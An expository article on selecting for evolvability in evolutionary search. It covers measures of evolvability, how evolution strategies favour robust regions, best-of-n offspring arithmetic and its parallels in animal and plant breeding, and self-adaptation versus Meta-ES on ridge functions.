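# Selecting for evolvability in evolutionary search

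## Fitness, evolvability and how an evolution strategy works

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that improve a design by repeatedly changing and scoring it. The program starts with one or more candidates, such as a list of a neural network's weights. It makes copies of a candidate with small random changes (mutation), scores each copy on a task, and uses the scores to choose which candidates to keep and copy next (selection). A candidate's fitness is its current score on the task, and its offspring are its mutated copies. Engineers use these methods when they can score a design but have no formula for improving it.

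Most versions select on fitness alone, which can fail badly if mutations rarely or never improve a candidate. *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (Wagner and Altenberg, 1996) describes an early case from 1959, when Friedberg tried to evolve working computer programs by mutating and selecting their code. The mutations in effect scrambled what the programs did, so there were no improvements to select. Koza also relied on random variation and selection, but in 1992 he got much further by storing programs as branching trees and recombining the branches. Friedberg's programs lacked what Wagner and Altenberg call evolvability, "the ability of random variations to sometimes produce improvement".

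Single candidates differ in this respect too. Suppose one parent scores 10 and sits on a peak, where every mutation makes it worse. Another scores 8 and sits on a slope, where half of all mutations add three points and the other half subtract three. A search that selects only for fitness and has room for one parent keeps the first, and it will never get past 10 as long as its mutations stay the same size. If it kept the second, it would probably have an offspring scoring 11 one generation later. If there are no generations left to run, the first parent is the right one to keep. The choice therefore depends on the horizon, meaning how many generations ahead the search judges a candidate's promise.

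A search program cannot tell how evolvable a candidate is from its score. Wagner and Altenberg compare the tendency to vary to solubility, which describes how a substance would behave in a solvent, not its current state. Just as someone has to put the substance in water to see whether it dissolves, the program has to make offspring and score them, which takes trials it could have used elsewhere.

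### Measures of evolvability

Researchers have no agreed definition of evolvability, as Mengistu, Lehman and Clune (2016) acknowledge in *Evolvability Search* before choosing one. Katona, Franks and Walker (2021), in *Quality Evolvability ES*, group the measures relevant to computing under adaptiveness, behavioural diversity and innovation.

Adaptiveness is how often offspring score higher than their parent, and by how much. It derives from a stricter definition of evolvability in Altenberg (1994), *The Evolution of Evolvability in Genetic Programming*: "the ability of a population to produce variants fitter than any yet existing". An offspring that scores 9 improves on the slope parent at 8, but it is no advance for a population that already holds a 10. Altenberg's definition therefore depends on the few best offspring, the upper tail, and hardly at all on the typical one. *The Schema Theorem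 and Price's Theorem* argues that a genetic algorithm, which breeds a population by mutation and recombination, can beat random search only if the fitness of parents correlates with the upper tail of their offspring's fitness. Fitness-only search relies on that correlation, which does not hold for the two parents above.

To measure behavioural diversity, the researcher ignores scores and chooses a behaviour characterisation, a few numbers that describe what a candidate does, such as a robot's final position. The measure is how widely the offspring spread on those numbers. Mengistu and colleagues chose this definition partly because it does not depend on the goal of the search. They also argue that a candidate with more varied offspring can often adapt faster. The numbers must be chosen carefully. Katona and colleagues give the example of a robot in a maze, described by where it ends up. In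 a closed maze, only robots that learn to navigate reach new places. If the maze is open on one side, robots can achieve high diversity by wandering out, without learning to navigate.

Innovation is the capacity to produce offspring unlike anything seen before. A program can measure it by keeping an archive of past behaviours and calculating each offspring's distance from them. The measure therefore depends on history. The first robot whose offspring walk backwards counts as innovative, but an identical robot found later in the same run does not.

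Some authors use "evolvability" for another quantity, the average score of the offspring. *BONSAI* (2026), a method that searches over text documents called skills, defines it as the expected fitness of the documents that mutation can reach from a given one. The motivation resembles the example of the peak. Two documents can have equal scores, but one may sit on a broad plateau, where nearby rewrites score just as well, and the other on a narrow peak, where they score worse.

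These measures can disagree completely. The table below shows five invented robots, each with four offspring, on a straight track. The score is the distance walked forwards, which is negative if the robot went backwards. This distance is also the behaviour characterisation.

| Robot | Own score | Offspring scores | Mean | Best | Share that beat the parent | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
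| Peak | 10 | 6, 7, 7, 8 | 7 | 8 | none | 0.5 |
| Plateau | 9 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | none | 0 |
| Slope | 8 | 5, 5, 11, 11 | 8 | 11 | half | 9 |
| Long shot | 6 | 2, 2, 2, 14 | 5 | 14 | a quarter | 27 |
| Two-way | 9 | −9, −9, 9, 9 | 0 | 9 | none | 81 |

Fitness-only search picks Peak. Selection on the mean offspring picks Plateau, selection on the best offspring picks Long shot, and selection on the share of improved offspring picks Slope. Selection on variety picks Two-way. None of Two-way's offspring improves on it, but it would be an excellent parent if the task changed to walking backwards. A claim that a method "selects for evolvability" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which column the method used.

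Biologists use the word more broadly. In their review *Evolvability*, Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025) define it as the ability of organisms to produce and maintain heritable variation. Over a few generations, this ability depends mostly on the heritable differences a population already contains. Over long periods, it depends on how development turns changes in DNA into changes in the body. Katona and colleagues set the short-term sense aside for computing, since existing differences cannot sustain evolution for long without a supply of new ones. They add that where a candidate is a plain list of weights, with no developmental program between the genes and the body, a search can become more evolvable only by moving to points whose neighbours are good.

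### The evolution strategy

The robot experiments centre on an evolution strategy (ES), a name that covers many algorithms going back to the 1960s. The relevant version comes from *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, by Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI (2017). It keeps a single list of network weights, the central individual θ, from one generation to the next, rather than a population. It treats random variants around θ as that individual's offspring.

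F(θ) is the total reward that a network with weights θ earns in one episode of the task. The user sets a noise size σ, a step size α and a number of offspring n. Each generation then runs as follows.

1. Draw n random vectors ε₁, …, εₙ, each with one independent entry per weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Build the offspring θ + σεᵢ, run each one through an episode, and record its score Fᵢ.
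3. Multiply each random vector by the score it earned and add up the results.
4. Move the central individual: θ ← θ + α · (1/(nσ)) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ.
5. Throw the offspring away and start again from the new θ.

High-scoring offspring pull the centre towards themselves more strongly than low-scoring ones. The quantity that this procedure increases is the expected score of a random offspring,

J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)],

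and step 4 uses a sample estimate of its gradient,

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) · E[F(θ + σε) · ε].

The second formula contains no derivative of F. J averages F over a bell-shaped distribution, and shifting the centre of that distribution changes how likely each point is in a smooth, known way, even if F changes abruptly. We can therefore differentiate the probabilities instead of F. This suits robots, whose reward may change abruptly when a foot slips.

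Suppose there is a single weight, σ = 1, and the two offspring use ε = +1 and ε = −1. On the slope they score 11 and 5, so the estimate is (11 − 5)/2 = 3 and the centre moves up. On a peak where both score 7, the estimate is zero and the centre does not move.

Salimans and colleagues used such mirrored pairs to reduce noise in the estimate. They also replaced the raw scores with ranks before summing, which stops one extreme score from dominating the step but means that the actual update follows the mean score only approximately. They tried adapting σ during training, saw no benefit, and left it fixed. Keeping σ fixed considerably affects what ES finds.

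The practical attraction of ES was its speed on many processors. If every machine knows the random seeds of the others, each needs to send only one number per episode. On the Humanoid walking task, training took about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. Its data efficiency relative to TRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a network's action probabilities, varied by task. To match TRPO's final performance, ES needed 0.58 times as much simulated experience on Half-Cheetah but nearly eight times as much on Walker2d, another walking task. More recently, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used ES to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters, and outperformed established reinforcement learning methods in several respects.

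Three simulated robots recur in the experiments. Half-Cheetah is a two-dimensional runner that has six joints and can move only forwards or backwards. Ant has four legs and eight joints and can walk in any direction across a plane. Humanoid has a human-like body, must walk on two legs without falling over, and is by far the hardest of the three to train. A neural network takes each robot's position, speed and joint angles as input and sets the turning force at every joint. The basic score rewards forward travel, and some researchers add obstacles that make the task deceptive.

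Humanoid results from different simulators are not directly comparable. Katona and colleagues point out that the PyBullet simulator gives the Humanoid network 44 inputs, while MuJoCo gives it 376. Standard ES had reliably solved the MuJoCo version, but only some of their PyBullet runs found networks that could succeed, and those networks succeeded only some of the time.

### Why ES ends up in robust regions

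J(θ) is the mean score of the offspring. The central individual's own score, F(θ), appears nowhere in the update. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, worked out what follows from this. For a smooth F and small σ, a Taylor expansion gives

J(θ) ≈ F(θ) + (σ²/2) · (the sum of the second derivatives of F at θ).

At a sharp peak the second derivatives are large and negative, so J falls well below F, while on a plateau they are near zero and J stays close to F. ES therefore gives up some fitness to reach flatter regions, and the amount it gives up for a given reduction in curvature grows with σ².

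Lehman and colleagues first showed the effect on artificial landscapes with two parameters. One, the Donut, is a smooth hill with its top replaced by a hole that scores zero. With σ = 0.16, ES settled with its centre in the middle of the hole, where the central individual scores zero but the offspring around it score well on average. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the edge of the hole, as ordinary gradient ascent does. On a ridge that narrows as it rises, ES with σ = 0.12 stalled partway because too many offspring fell off the sides, while gradient ascent reached the end.

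A wide cloud helps on other landscapes. On a slope dotted with small local peaks, ES with σ = 0.16 passed over them to the true maximum, while ES with σ = 0.002 got stuck on the first. With σ = 0.18, ES also crossed a flat gap of zero score to reach higher ground, but it stayed where it was when the researchers removed that higher ground. ES could respond to the difference because some of its offspring landed on the far side of the gap. Gradient ascent with momentum, which keeps moving in the direction it has been going, crossed in both cases, even when there was nothing to gain. None of the settings was best on every landscape.

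The same team then tested whether the effect holds in a real network, with about 167,000 weights, on Humanoid. They trained ten networks each with ES, TRPO and a genetic algorithm, all to a score of about 6,000. They then made 1,000 random perturbations of every network and divided the median score of the perturbed copies by the score of the original. The ES networks kept significantly more of their performance than either of the others. This is partly unsurprising, since the perturbations had σ = 0.02, the same size used in ES training. More tellingly, the genetic algorithm's networks were also less robust when perturbed only by the much smaller amount used in their own training (σ = 0.00224).

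The size of the perturbations pulls ES towards flat ground, and adding offspring does not remove this pull. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) may seem to conflict with this, because it proves that the ES estimate approaches a finite-difference estimate, the textbook way to approximate a slope by comparing the score at nearby points with the score at the centre. The two estimates differ by the central score times the average perturbation, which shrinks towards zero as the number of offspring grows. The proof is sound, but its finite differences use perturbations of the same size as those of ES, whereas Lehman and colleagues contrasted ES with traditional finite differences, which use tiny perturbations. Lehman and colleagues agree that ES behaves like ordinary gradient ascent once σ is small enough.

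So standard ES already selects on a property of the offspring, even though it uses only task scores. That property is robustness, meaning that the offspring do well on average. Plateau has the highest value in the Mean column of the table above, but it is a poor place to continue searching from because all its offspring score the same, so the ES gradient there is zero. ES does not reward variety for its own sake, and it would rank Long shot, with its one offspring at 14, below Peak.

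Robustness may still help later evolution, since a lineage can try more mutations if most of its mutants still work. Lehman and colleagues call the link between robustness and evolvability nuanced and probably dependent on the task, because some tasks may need certain weights set precisely, and a search that favors robustness will miss those solutions. In biology, according to Pélabon and colleagues, robustness could raise evolvability by letting hidden genetic differences build up in a population until conditions change and some of them prove useful. An ES that discards its offspring every generation cannot accumulate such differences.

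To get varied offspring from ES, one has to change the quantity it averages. *Evolvability ES* (Gajewski, Clune and colleagues, 2019) replaces the offspring's scores with the spread of their behaviour. This needs no extra episodes, because the runs used to score an offspring also show where it went.

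## When choosing parents by their offspring should pay

Whether a search benefits from judging parents by their offspring depends on how many offspring it will make, how much parents differ in the offspring they produce, and how much computation it takes to measure that difference. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of each.

### The expected best offspring

Suppose the scores of a parent's offspring roughly follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. If the search makes n offspring and keeps the best one, the score it can expect is

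E[best of n] = m + c(n) · s,

where c(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a single offspring c(n) is 0, for five it is 1.16, and after that it grows more and more slowly. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* supplies a formula for it, c(n) ≈ (0.2069 · ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which gives 2.50 for 100 offspring. The exact value is 2.51.

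Suppose parent A scores 100, and its offspring have a mean score of 98 with a deviation of 1. Parent B scores 95, and its offspring have a mean score of 93 with a deviation of 4.

| Offspring made | c(n) | Expected best from A | Expected best from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 98.0 | 93.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 99.2 | 97.7 |
| 13 | 1.67 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 100.5 | 103.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 101.2 | 106.0 |

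The order changes at about 13 offspring, where c(n) equals the gap in means divided by the gap in deviations, here 5/3. A search that can produce only five offspring should use A, and one that can produce 100 should use B.

Selection on the mean, maximum or variance of offspring amounts to using different weights in this formula. Selection on the mean sets the weight on s to zero and always picks A. Selection on the maximum uses c(n), so its choice depends on n. Selection on the variance ignores m and always picks B, and would do so even if the mean of B's offspring were 50. The best of 100 offspring from B would then score about 60, and B would not overtake A until c(n) reached 16, which would take more offspring than any computer could run.

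The table assumes that the search discards the parent. A search that stores its best candidate keeps A's score of 100 whatever happens next, so only offspring that score above 100 improve on it. About 4.0% of B's offspring do, compared with 2.3% of A's, and B's lead widens at higher scores. B is therefore the better parent for such a search, even if there is time for only one offspring.

The formula also assumes that offspring scores are normally distributed. Suppose a walking robot scores 95, and its mutations usually change nothing but make it fall over one time in ten, for a score of 75. Its offspring have a mean score of 93 and a standard deviation of 6, so the formula predicts that the best of 100 will score 108. The best will actually score 95, because none of the mutations raise the score. Where mutations mostly do damage, it is safer to look at the top offspring's scores directly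 than to infer them from the standard deviation.

### Spread that a search can use

Identical robots also get different scores if the starting position varies between episodes. This noise widens the recorded spread but does not help the search, because offspring do not inherit a lucky episode. Suppose noise with a deviation of 4 affects every score. A's offspring then appear to have a deviation of 4.1, more than B's true figure. The best of 100 will have a recorded score of about 108, but it would average about 98.6 if it were run many more times.

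We correct the formula by multiplying s, which is still the true, heritable deviation, by h, the square root of the heritable share of the score variance. With this noise, h is 0.24 for A and 0.71 for B. The expected true score of the offspring selected from 100 is then 98.6 for A and 100.1 for B, and B overtakes A at about 24 offspring instead of 13. Noise therefore makes B less attractive, and it also makes A's offspring look more varied than they are.

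Variety of behaviour affects the formula only through s. Suppose a robot is rewarded for walking forwards, and its offspring all get equally far forward but end up at different distances to the left and right. A behaviour characterisation based on final position would rate this parent highly, but s is zero, so the search gains nothing by choosing it. If an Ant's offspring scatter in every direction, some go forwards, and selecting for variety can help. Behaviours that score no better now might still lead to better ones several generations later. But selecting for variety helps only if some of it eventually leads to higher scores, and a researcher who chooses a behaviour characterisation assumes that it will.

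### The price of measuring offspring

So far we have assumed that m and s are known. In practice a search has to estimate them from test offspring, each of which uses an evaluation. With k test offspring per candidate, a fixed budget covers only about 1/k as many candidates. For example, 10,000 episodes can score 10,000 candidates once each, or 476 candidates and 20 offspring of each. Evolvability Search, the method of Mengistu and colleagues, evaluates a full set of test offspring for every candidate.

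Even 20 offspring give only a rough estimate. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of an estimated standard deviation is about 1/√(2(k − 1)), where k is the number of offspring. This is 16% for k = 20, and halving it would take 77 offspring. If the search were going to make 100 offspring and compared A and B using 20 test offspring from each, it would wrongly choose A about one time in ten. With five from each, it would do so about three times in ten.

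c(n) also shows how much a search loses by looking at fewer candidates. If candidates vary normally, the best of 10,000 is 3.85 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 476 is 3.02 above it, or 78% as far. Let r be the correlation between a candidate's own score and the expected score of its best future offspring. Fitness-only search then improves that expected score by 3.85r standard deviations, while a search that measures offspring perfectly improves it by 3.02. Measuring offspring is therefore better only if r is below 0.78, and r must be lower still if the measurements contain errors.

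How low r is depends mostly on one ratio. Assume that a candidate's score predicts the mean of its offspring exactly and that s varies independently of m. Then

r = 1/√(1 + c(n)² · t), with t = Var(s)/Var(m),

where both variances are taken across the candidates. For 100 future offspring, r falls below 0.78 once t exceeds about 0.1. In other words, the deviations must differ between candidates at least a third as much as the means do. If all parents have about equally varied offspring, there is nothing to choose between them except the mean, and the current score already predicts that at no extra cost.

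Testing a candidate's offspring adds less computation when the search can also use those offspring. It can keep a good one as a new candidate, and an evolution strategy has to run its offspring anyway. Some searches over programs go further and score a candidate by the descendants it has already produced.

### A longer horizon

In the example, both parents have offspring that average two points below them. Suppose that this stays true in later generations, that offspring inherit their parent's deviation, and that the search makes five offspring per generation and continues from the best. A's lineage then changes by −2 + 1.16 = −0.84 points per generation, and B's by −2 + 4 × 1.16 = +2.65 points. A's lineage leads 99.2 to 97.7 after one generation, but B's leads 100.3 to 98.3 after two.

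After T generations, B's lineage is ahead if c(n) is greater than 5/(3T). This requires at least 13 offspring per generation when T = 1, three when T = 2, and two when T = 3. A longer horizon can therefore substitute for a large number of offspring, because the lineage benefits from its greater spread in every generation.

This works only if the spread itself is heritable. If both lineages had a deviation of 2 from the second generation onwards, A's lineage would keep its 1.5-point lead from the first generation, however long the search ran. The spread may also shrink as a lineage improves and further improvements become harder to find.

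### Evidence from animal and plant breeding

Breeders have used nearly the same formula for fifty years. Schnell and Utz proposed the usefulness criterion in 1975 for deciding which plants to cross. In the notation of *Optimization of crossing strategy based on the usefulness criterion in interpopulation crosses*, it combines the expected mean μ of the progeny, their genetic standard deviation σ, and the h defined above:

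U = μ + i · h · σ.

The selection intensity i is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average of the selected offspring and the average of the whole family. It is 1.40 if the breeder keeps the top 20% and 2.67 if the breeder keeps the top 1%. If the breeder keeps only the best plant, i becomes c(n), and one of the criteria in *Comparison of genomic-enabled cross selection criteria for the improvement of inbred line* has this form. *Optimal implementation of genomic selection in clone breeding programs exemplified in potato* replaces h with the accuracy of the genetic predictions, so the spread gets less weight when the predictions are less accurate.

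Breeding makes a good test because breeders can avoid most of the work of measuring offspring. An animal carries two copies of each gene and passes on one of them at random, so its gametes (eggs or sperm) differ wherever the two copies differ. A breeder who has estimated the effects of genes from earlier records can calculate from an animal's DNA how variable its gametes will be, without raising any offspring. The mean is even easier to calculate, because an animal's breeding value is the summed effect of its genes, and the offspring of two parents have, on average, a breeding value halfway between theirs. Unlike an ES, which depends entirely on new mutations, breeding gets this spread from reshuffling variants that the population already has.

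Bijma, Wientjes and Calus (2019), in *Breeding Top Genotypes and Accelerating Response to Recurrent Selection by Selecting Parents*, proposed ranking animals by

I = breeding value + x · √2 · (standard deviation of the animal's gametes),

where x is the height of the breeder's cut-off, in standard deviations above the average. They calculated the effect over one generation, treating breeding values and gamete variances as known. With figures for Holstein-Friesian dairy cattle and only one animal in a thousand selected, the index raised the probability of breeding a top-ranking animal by about 36% compared with selection on breeding value alone. The response to selection rose by only about 3.6%.

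These two results are compatible because the extreme tail of a distribution is very sensitive to its spread. Suppose a cut-off lies 3.09 standard deviations above a family's mean, so that 0.10% of the offspring exceed it. If the standard deviation increases by 10% and the mean stays the same, the cut-off is only 2.81 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.25% exceed it. Someone who wants one outstanding animal therefore has much more reason to care about spread than someone who wants a better herd.

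#### Looking two generations ahead

The best cross also depends on whether the breeder wants an outstanding offspring or an outstanding grand-offspring. *Improving selection decisions with mating information by accounting for Mendelian sampling variances* (Niehoff, ten Napel and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three animals of equal breeding value, where the first can mate with either of the other two. The second animal has variable gametes, with a variance of 0.5, so it is the better mate for producing an outstanding offspring. The third carries two identical copies of every gene, so its gametes are all the same. But its variants complement those of the first animal, so their offspring will have more variable gametes than offspring of the other mating (a variance of 0.625, against 0.5). This makes the third animal the better choice for producing an outstanding grand-offspring.

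The same team simulated 21 generations of a breeding programme 100 times for each selection rule. Every generation had 4,000 animals, of which 20 males and 20 females became parents. The rules used the true effects of all the genes. The table shows genetic gain relative to selection on breeding value alone.

| Selection rule | Generations ahead | Population average, generation 1 | Population average, generation 21 | 40 best animals, generation 1 | 40 best animals, generation 21 |
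|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index of Bijma and colleagues | 1 | −2.3% | +2.8% | +1.6% | +3.1% |
| Usefulness of the mating | 1 | −3.0% | +3.3% | +1.3% | +3.7% |
| Expected value of selected grand-offspring | 2 | −7.2% | +4.6% | +1.0% | +5.7% |

As the arithmetic predicts, the average was at first lower than under ordinary selection, and it was lowest under the rule that looked furthest ahead. By the fifth generation, the average was also higher under all three rules. The best animals were never worse than under ordinary selection. After 21 generations, looking two generations ahead had also preserved 36.5% of the population's original genetic standard deviation, compared with 27.1% under selection on breeding value.

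These advantages are real but small for a simulation in which the breeder knows every gene effect and selects one animal in a hundred.

#### Why the gains are small

Elsen, Raoul and Gilbert (2025), in *Is there an advantage of using genomic information to estimate gametic variances*, found that the size of the gain depends on t, the variance of the spreads divided by the variance of the means. They simulated 1,980 combinations of conditions, each 1,000 times, with 1,000 males and 1,000 females per generation and known gene effects. In the scenarios they report in detail, accounting for spread brought extra gain only after at least four generations. The advantage was at most 6.6% across all conditions, and for traits that depend on 1,000 genes, the cumulative gain over ten generations was below 2%.

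The number of genes matters because it determines t. If a trait depends on five genes, some animals have differing copies of four of them and others of none, so the spread among an animal's gametes varies greatly from one animal to another. With 1,000 genes, every animal has differing copies of hundreds of them, so the spreads are nearly equal. In these simulations, t was between 0.29 and 0.57 with five genes and 0.003 or less with 1,000.

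Gains were also smaller with five genes than with ten, because selection soon gave every animal the good variants and the spread disappeared. This is one reason the simple formula is too optimistic over many generations. With ten genes, the best results nearly always came from multiplying the deviation by 0.5, far less than the 2.67 that the usefulness criterion would use for the top 1%. An earlier simulation by other researchers found the opposite pattern, with larger gains for 200 genes than for 20. Elsen and colleagues list several differences that might explain this, including that the earlier work ran each scenario only four times, but they have not settled the question.

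The value of t in real herds is also unclear. Elsen and colleagues derived a value of about 0.014 from one set of published cattle data, and values between 0.16 and 0.36 from another, which covered four traits in three dairy breeds. At 0.014, the formula for r above gives a correlation of 0.96 between the mean and the expected best of 100 offspring, so the two would rank parents almost identically. At the higher values, the simulations imply an extra cumulative gain of 2.4% on average, and 5.9% at most, over ten generations.

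Elsen and colleagues also examined whether offspring inherit the spread, which is necessary for selection over a long horizon. A parent with two different copies of a gene has a 50% chance of producing an offspring that also has two different copies, however common the variants are. If both variants are equally common, half of all animals have differing copies, so the parent's copies don't help predict whether its offspring's will differ. They help a good deal if one variant is rare, because far fewer animals then have differing copies. Elsen and colleagues quote a formula from Bijma's team that gives a heritability of zero when the variants are equally common and 0.78 when one has a frequency of 10%.

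Plants allow much larger families than cattle do, which should favour selection on spread. Wang, Feldmann and Runcie (2024), in *Why usefulness is rarely useful*, tested this with DNA from 1,007 strawberry plants. They simulated traits that depended on between 4 and 1,024 genes, predicted the mean and deviation of the offspring for all 506,521 possible crosses, and chose ten crosses by predicted mean or by predicted usefulness. Choosing by usefulness never did worse on average, but it did clearly better only when there were few genes, heritability was moderate or high, and the breeder kept the top 1% of each family. The advantage was limited, again, because the crosses differed much more in their means than in their deviations. *Key Genetic Parameters for Population Management* reaches the same conclusion for livestock and calls the variance of an animal's offspring "of minor importance in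 a breeding program".

Wang and colleagues also tried choosing good parents first and then using spread to decide between crosses among them. This should help because good parents differ less in their means, which makes t larger. Predicted usefulness became more informative in some conditions, but the offspring were no better than when the breeder applied the criterion to all possible crosses.

#### When breeders have to estimate the spread

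Most of these simulations assumed that the breeder knew the gene effects exactly. *Practical Considerations When Using Mendelian Sampling Variances for Selection Decisions in Genomic* (Niehoff, ten Napel and Calus, 2024) simulated a pig-breeding programme in which the breeder had to estimate them from the animals' own records. After 20 generations, the largest gain over ordinary selection was a 2% higher genetic level among the boars sold to farms, achieved by combining the rule with the longest time horizon and the largest set of records. All the rules that considered spread did at least as well as ordinary selection on this measure, and they preserved up to 20% more genetic variance.

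Reports differ on how well breeders can estimate the spread. Niehoff and colleagues cite studies of dairy cattle that found medium to high accuracy, while Pook, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies to improve on selection based on estimated breeding values*, describe the accuracy as generally low. Checking the estimates takes many descendants. Elsen and colleagues cite work on wheat in which families needed more than 1,000 before the observed spread agreed well with the predicted one.

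Breeders can also preserve variety without estimating how much any individual's offspring vary. Pook and colleagues simulated 50 generations of a breeding programme that penalized candidates closely related to the animals with the highest estimated breeding values. Compared with selection on estimated breeding values alone, giving relatedness a weight of 17.5% raised long-term gain by 4.3% and reduced inbreeding by 15.8%, with no short-term loss of gain.

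## Mathematical results on ridges, where short-term selection makes steps too small

In the breeding simulations, looking further ahead gave slightly worse results at first and slightly better ones later. This conflict between short-term and long-term progress is much stronger on ridge functions, a family of simple test landscapes. Theorists have calculated how fast a search climbs these ridges and how that speed depends on how far ahead selection looks. These searches select the size of their own mutations as well as a solution.

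### The parabolic ridge and the sharp ridge

A candidate is a list of N numbers, x₁ to x_N. Its fitness on the parabolic ridge is

f(x) = x₁ − d · (x₂² + … + x_N²),

and on the sharp ridge it is

f(x) = x₁ − d · √(x₂² + … + x_N²).

The square root in the second formula is the candidate's distance from the x₁ axis, R, so the penalty is dR² on the parabolic ridge and dR on the sharp one. The landscape resembles a mountain crest that rises steadily forever and falls away on both sides. A candidate can raise its score by moving towards the crest or along it. Moving towards the crest stops raising the score once R is zero, so researchers measure progress as the average gain in x₁ per generation. Beyer, who analysed the ridge for searches with a single parent, treats it as a model of a search that is still far from its optimum.

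Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, recount that Schwefel's 1965 diploma thesis tested a search with one parent and one offspring on a two-dimensional parabolic ridge. Mutations moved the candidate between grid points, and the search could get stuck at a point whose neighbours were all worse. Suppose the crest runs diagonally through the grid points (0, 0) and (2, 1), and d = 8. From (0, 0), a step to (1, 0) lowers the score by 0.71 and a step to (1, 1) lowers it by 0.26. A jump to (2, 1) raises the score by 2.24, but it changes the first coordinate by two, so a search that changes each coordinate by at most one never leaves (0, 0).

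This result led researchers to use continuous variables and normally distributed mutations, which can have any size. The search then needs a rule for choosing the typical mutation size, σ.

### Why self-adaptation settles on short steps

On a smooth landscape, as the step size σ approaches zero, the share of offspring that beat their parent approaches one half, but progress approaches zero. Selecting step sizes by this share would therefore favour steps too short to be useful. An early rule by Rechenberg, another founder of the field, guards against this by lengthening the steps whenever more than one mutation in five succeeds.

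Mutative self-adaptation leaves the choice of σ to evolution. Each generation runs as follows.

1. Give every offspring its own step size, for example by multiplying or dividing the parent's by 1.3.
2. Mutate each offspring's other numbers with that step size.
3. Score the offspring and keep the best.
4. Pass on the step sizes of the survivors, or their average, together with their positions.

The method selects step sizes indirectly, relying on a statistical link between an offspring's step size and its fitness (Meyer-Nieberg, 2007, *Self-Adaptation in Evolution Strategies*). On a ridge, that link can favour the wrong step size.

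As a worked example, the equations in *Step Length Adaptation on Ridge Functions* (Arnold and MacLeod, 2006) can be applied to a parabolic ridge with N = 100 and d = 0.5, and a search that makes ten offspring each generation and keeps only the best. With σ = 0.01, the search settles about 0.62 from the axis, where the outward drift from random mutations balances the inward pull of selection. In the next generation, five of the ten offspring use σ = 0.01 and the other five use σ = 0.03.

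In 100 dimensions, a random mutation points almost entirely sideways, so it carries the offspring away from the axis. This lowers the score by dσ²N on average, which is 0.005 for the short steps and 0.045 for the long ones. Selecting the best of five offspring adds about 0.014 with short steps and 0.041 with long ones, because it picks offspring that happened to move in a useful direction. On average, the best short-step offspring therefore scores about 0.009 above the parent, while the best long-step offspring scores about 0.004 below it, so selection favors the short step size.

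But the longer steps would eventually do better. A search that always used σ = 0.03 would settle further out, at a distance of 1.25, and advance by 0.029 per generation instead of 0.013. If two separate populations started from the same parent and each made ten offspring per generation, the one with longer steps would on average trail for eight generations and lead from the ninth. Self-adaptation favors the shorter steps because it selects after only one generation.

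Beyer and Schwefel call this kind of failure "opportunism".

Keeping several parents worsens the problem. Many evolution strategies average the µ best offspring to form the next central individual. The offspring's sideways movements largely cancel out because they are nearly independent, so a search that averages can take longer steps. But self-adaptation compares offspring before the averaging, when each one's fitness is still reduced by its full sideways movement. Arnold and MacLeod found that self-adaptation progresses fastest with a single parent. If the search keeps half or more of its offspring, the step size shrinks to zero and progress stops.

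### Competing populations in isolation

In 1992 Herdy compared self-adaptation with a hierarchical evolution strategy, or Meta-ES, which gives each step size more time before evaluating it. Arnold and MacLeod report that in these experiments self-adaptation often performed poorly on ridges, and that isolating the competing populations made selection less likely to reward individuals with short steps. Isolation could hurt performance on the sphere, a bowl-shaped landscape where the search must adapt quickly because the best step size keeps shrinking near the optimum.

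The standard notation for a Meta-ES is

[µ′/ρ′, λ′(µ/ρ, λ)^γ].

The symbols inside the round brackets describe an ordinary evolution strategy, which makes λ offspring per generation, keeps the best µ as parents, and combines ρ of them to make each new offspring. The exponent γ is the isolation period, the number of generations each population runs on its own. The primed symbols describe the outer level, which starts λ′ populations, keeps the best µ′, and combines the settings of ρ′ of them.

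Arnold and MacLeod analysed the simplest useful version, [1, 2(µ/µ, λ)^γ]. Two populations start from the same point, one with a step size somewhat above the current value and the other with a step size somewhat below it. After γ generations in isolation, the search compares the scores of their central individuals and continues from the better one with its step size. This selects directly on the performance of a lineage. Ordinary self-adaptation is the special case in which every population has one member and isolation lasts one generation.

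#### How the isolation period sets the speed

For the parabolic ridge, the result follows from weighing a one-off cost against a recurring gain. Let u = (2dR)², the squared distance from the axis adjusted for steepness. A population that has settled at distance u advances at the rate

P = 2u/(1 + u),

in units of µc²/(2dN) per generation. Here c is the average of the µ largest of λ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.07 for the best three of ten. Longer steps mean a larger u and faster progress, with an upper limit of P = 2.

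Over one isolation period, the population collects γ generations of this progress, but its distance from the axis lowers its score by u/(4d). Multiplying everything by 4d, we find that the outer level favours the step size that maximises

2γ*P − u, with γ* = γµc²/N.

The maximum lies at u = 2√γ* − 1, which gives

P = 2 − 1/√γ*.

The shortfall from the best possible speed is therefore 1/√γ*, and halving it takes an isolation period four times as long.

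The table uses Arnold and MacLeod's formulas to compare the methods on a parabolic ridge with N = 400. The search averages the best three of ten offspring in every row except the one for a single parent. Step sizes are in units of µc/(2dN), and all rows use the units for three parents.

| Method | Generations before each comparison | Step size | Progress per generation | Progress per ten evaluations |
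|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-adaptation, three parents | 1 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Self-adaptation, one parent | 1 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Cumulative adaptation | none | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Meta-ES, γ* = 1 | 117 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Meta-ES, γ* = 4 | 470 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Meta-ES, γ* = 16 | 1,880 | 4.95 | 1.75 | 0.88 |
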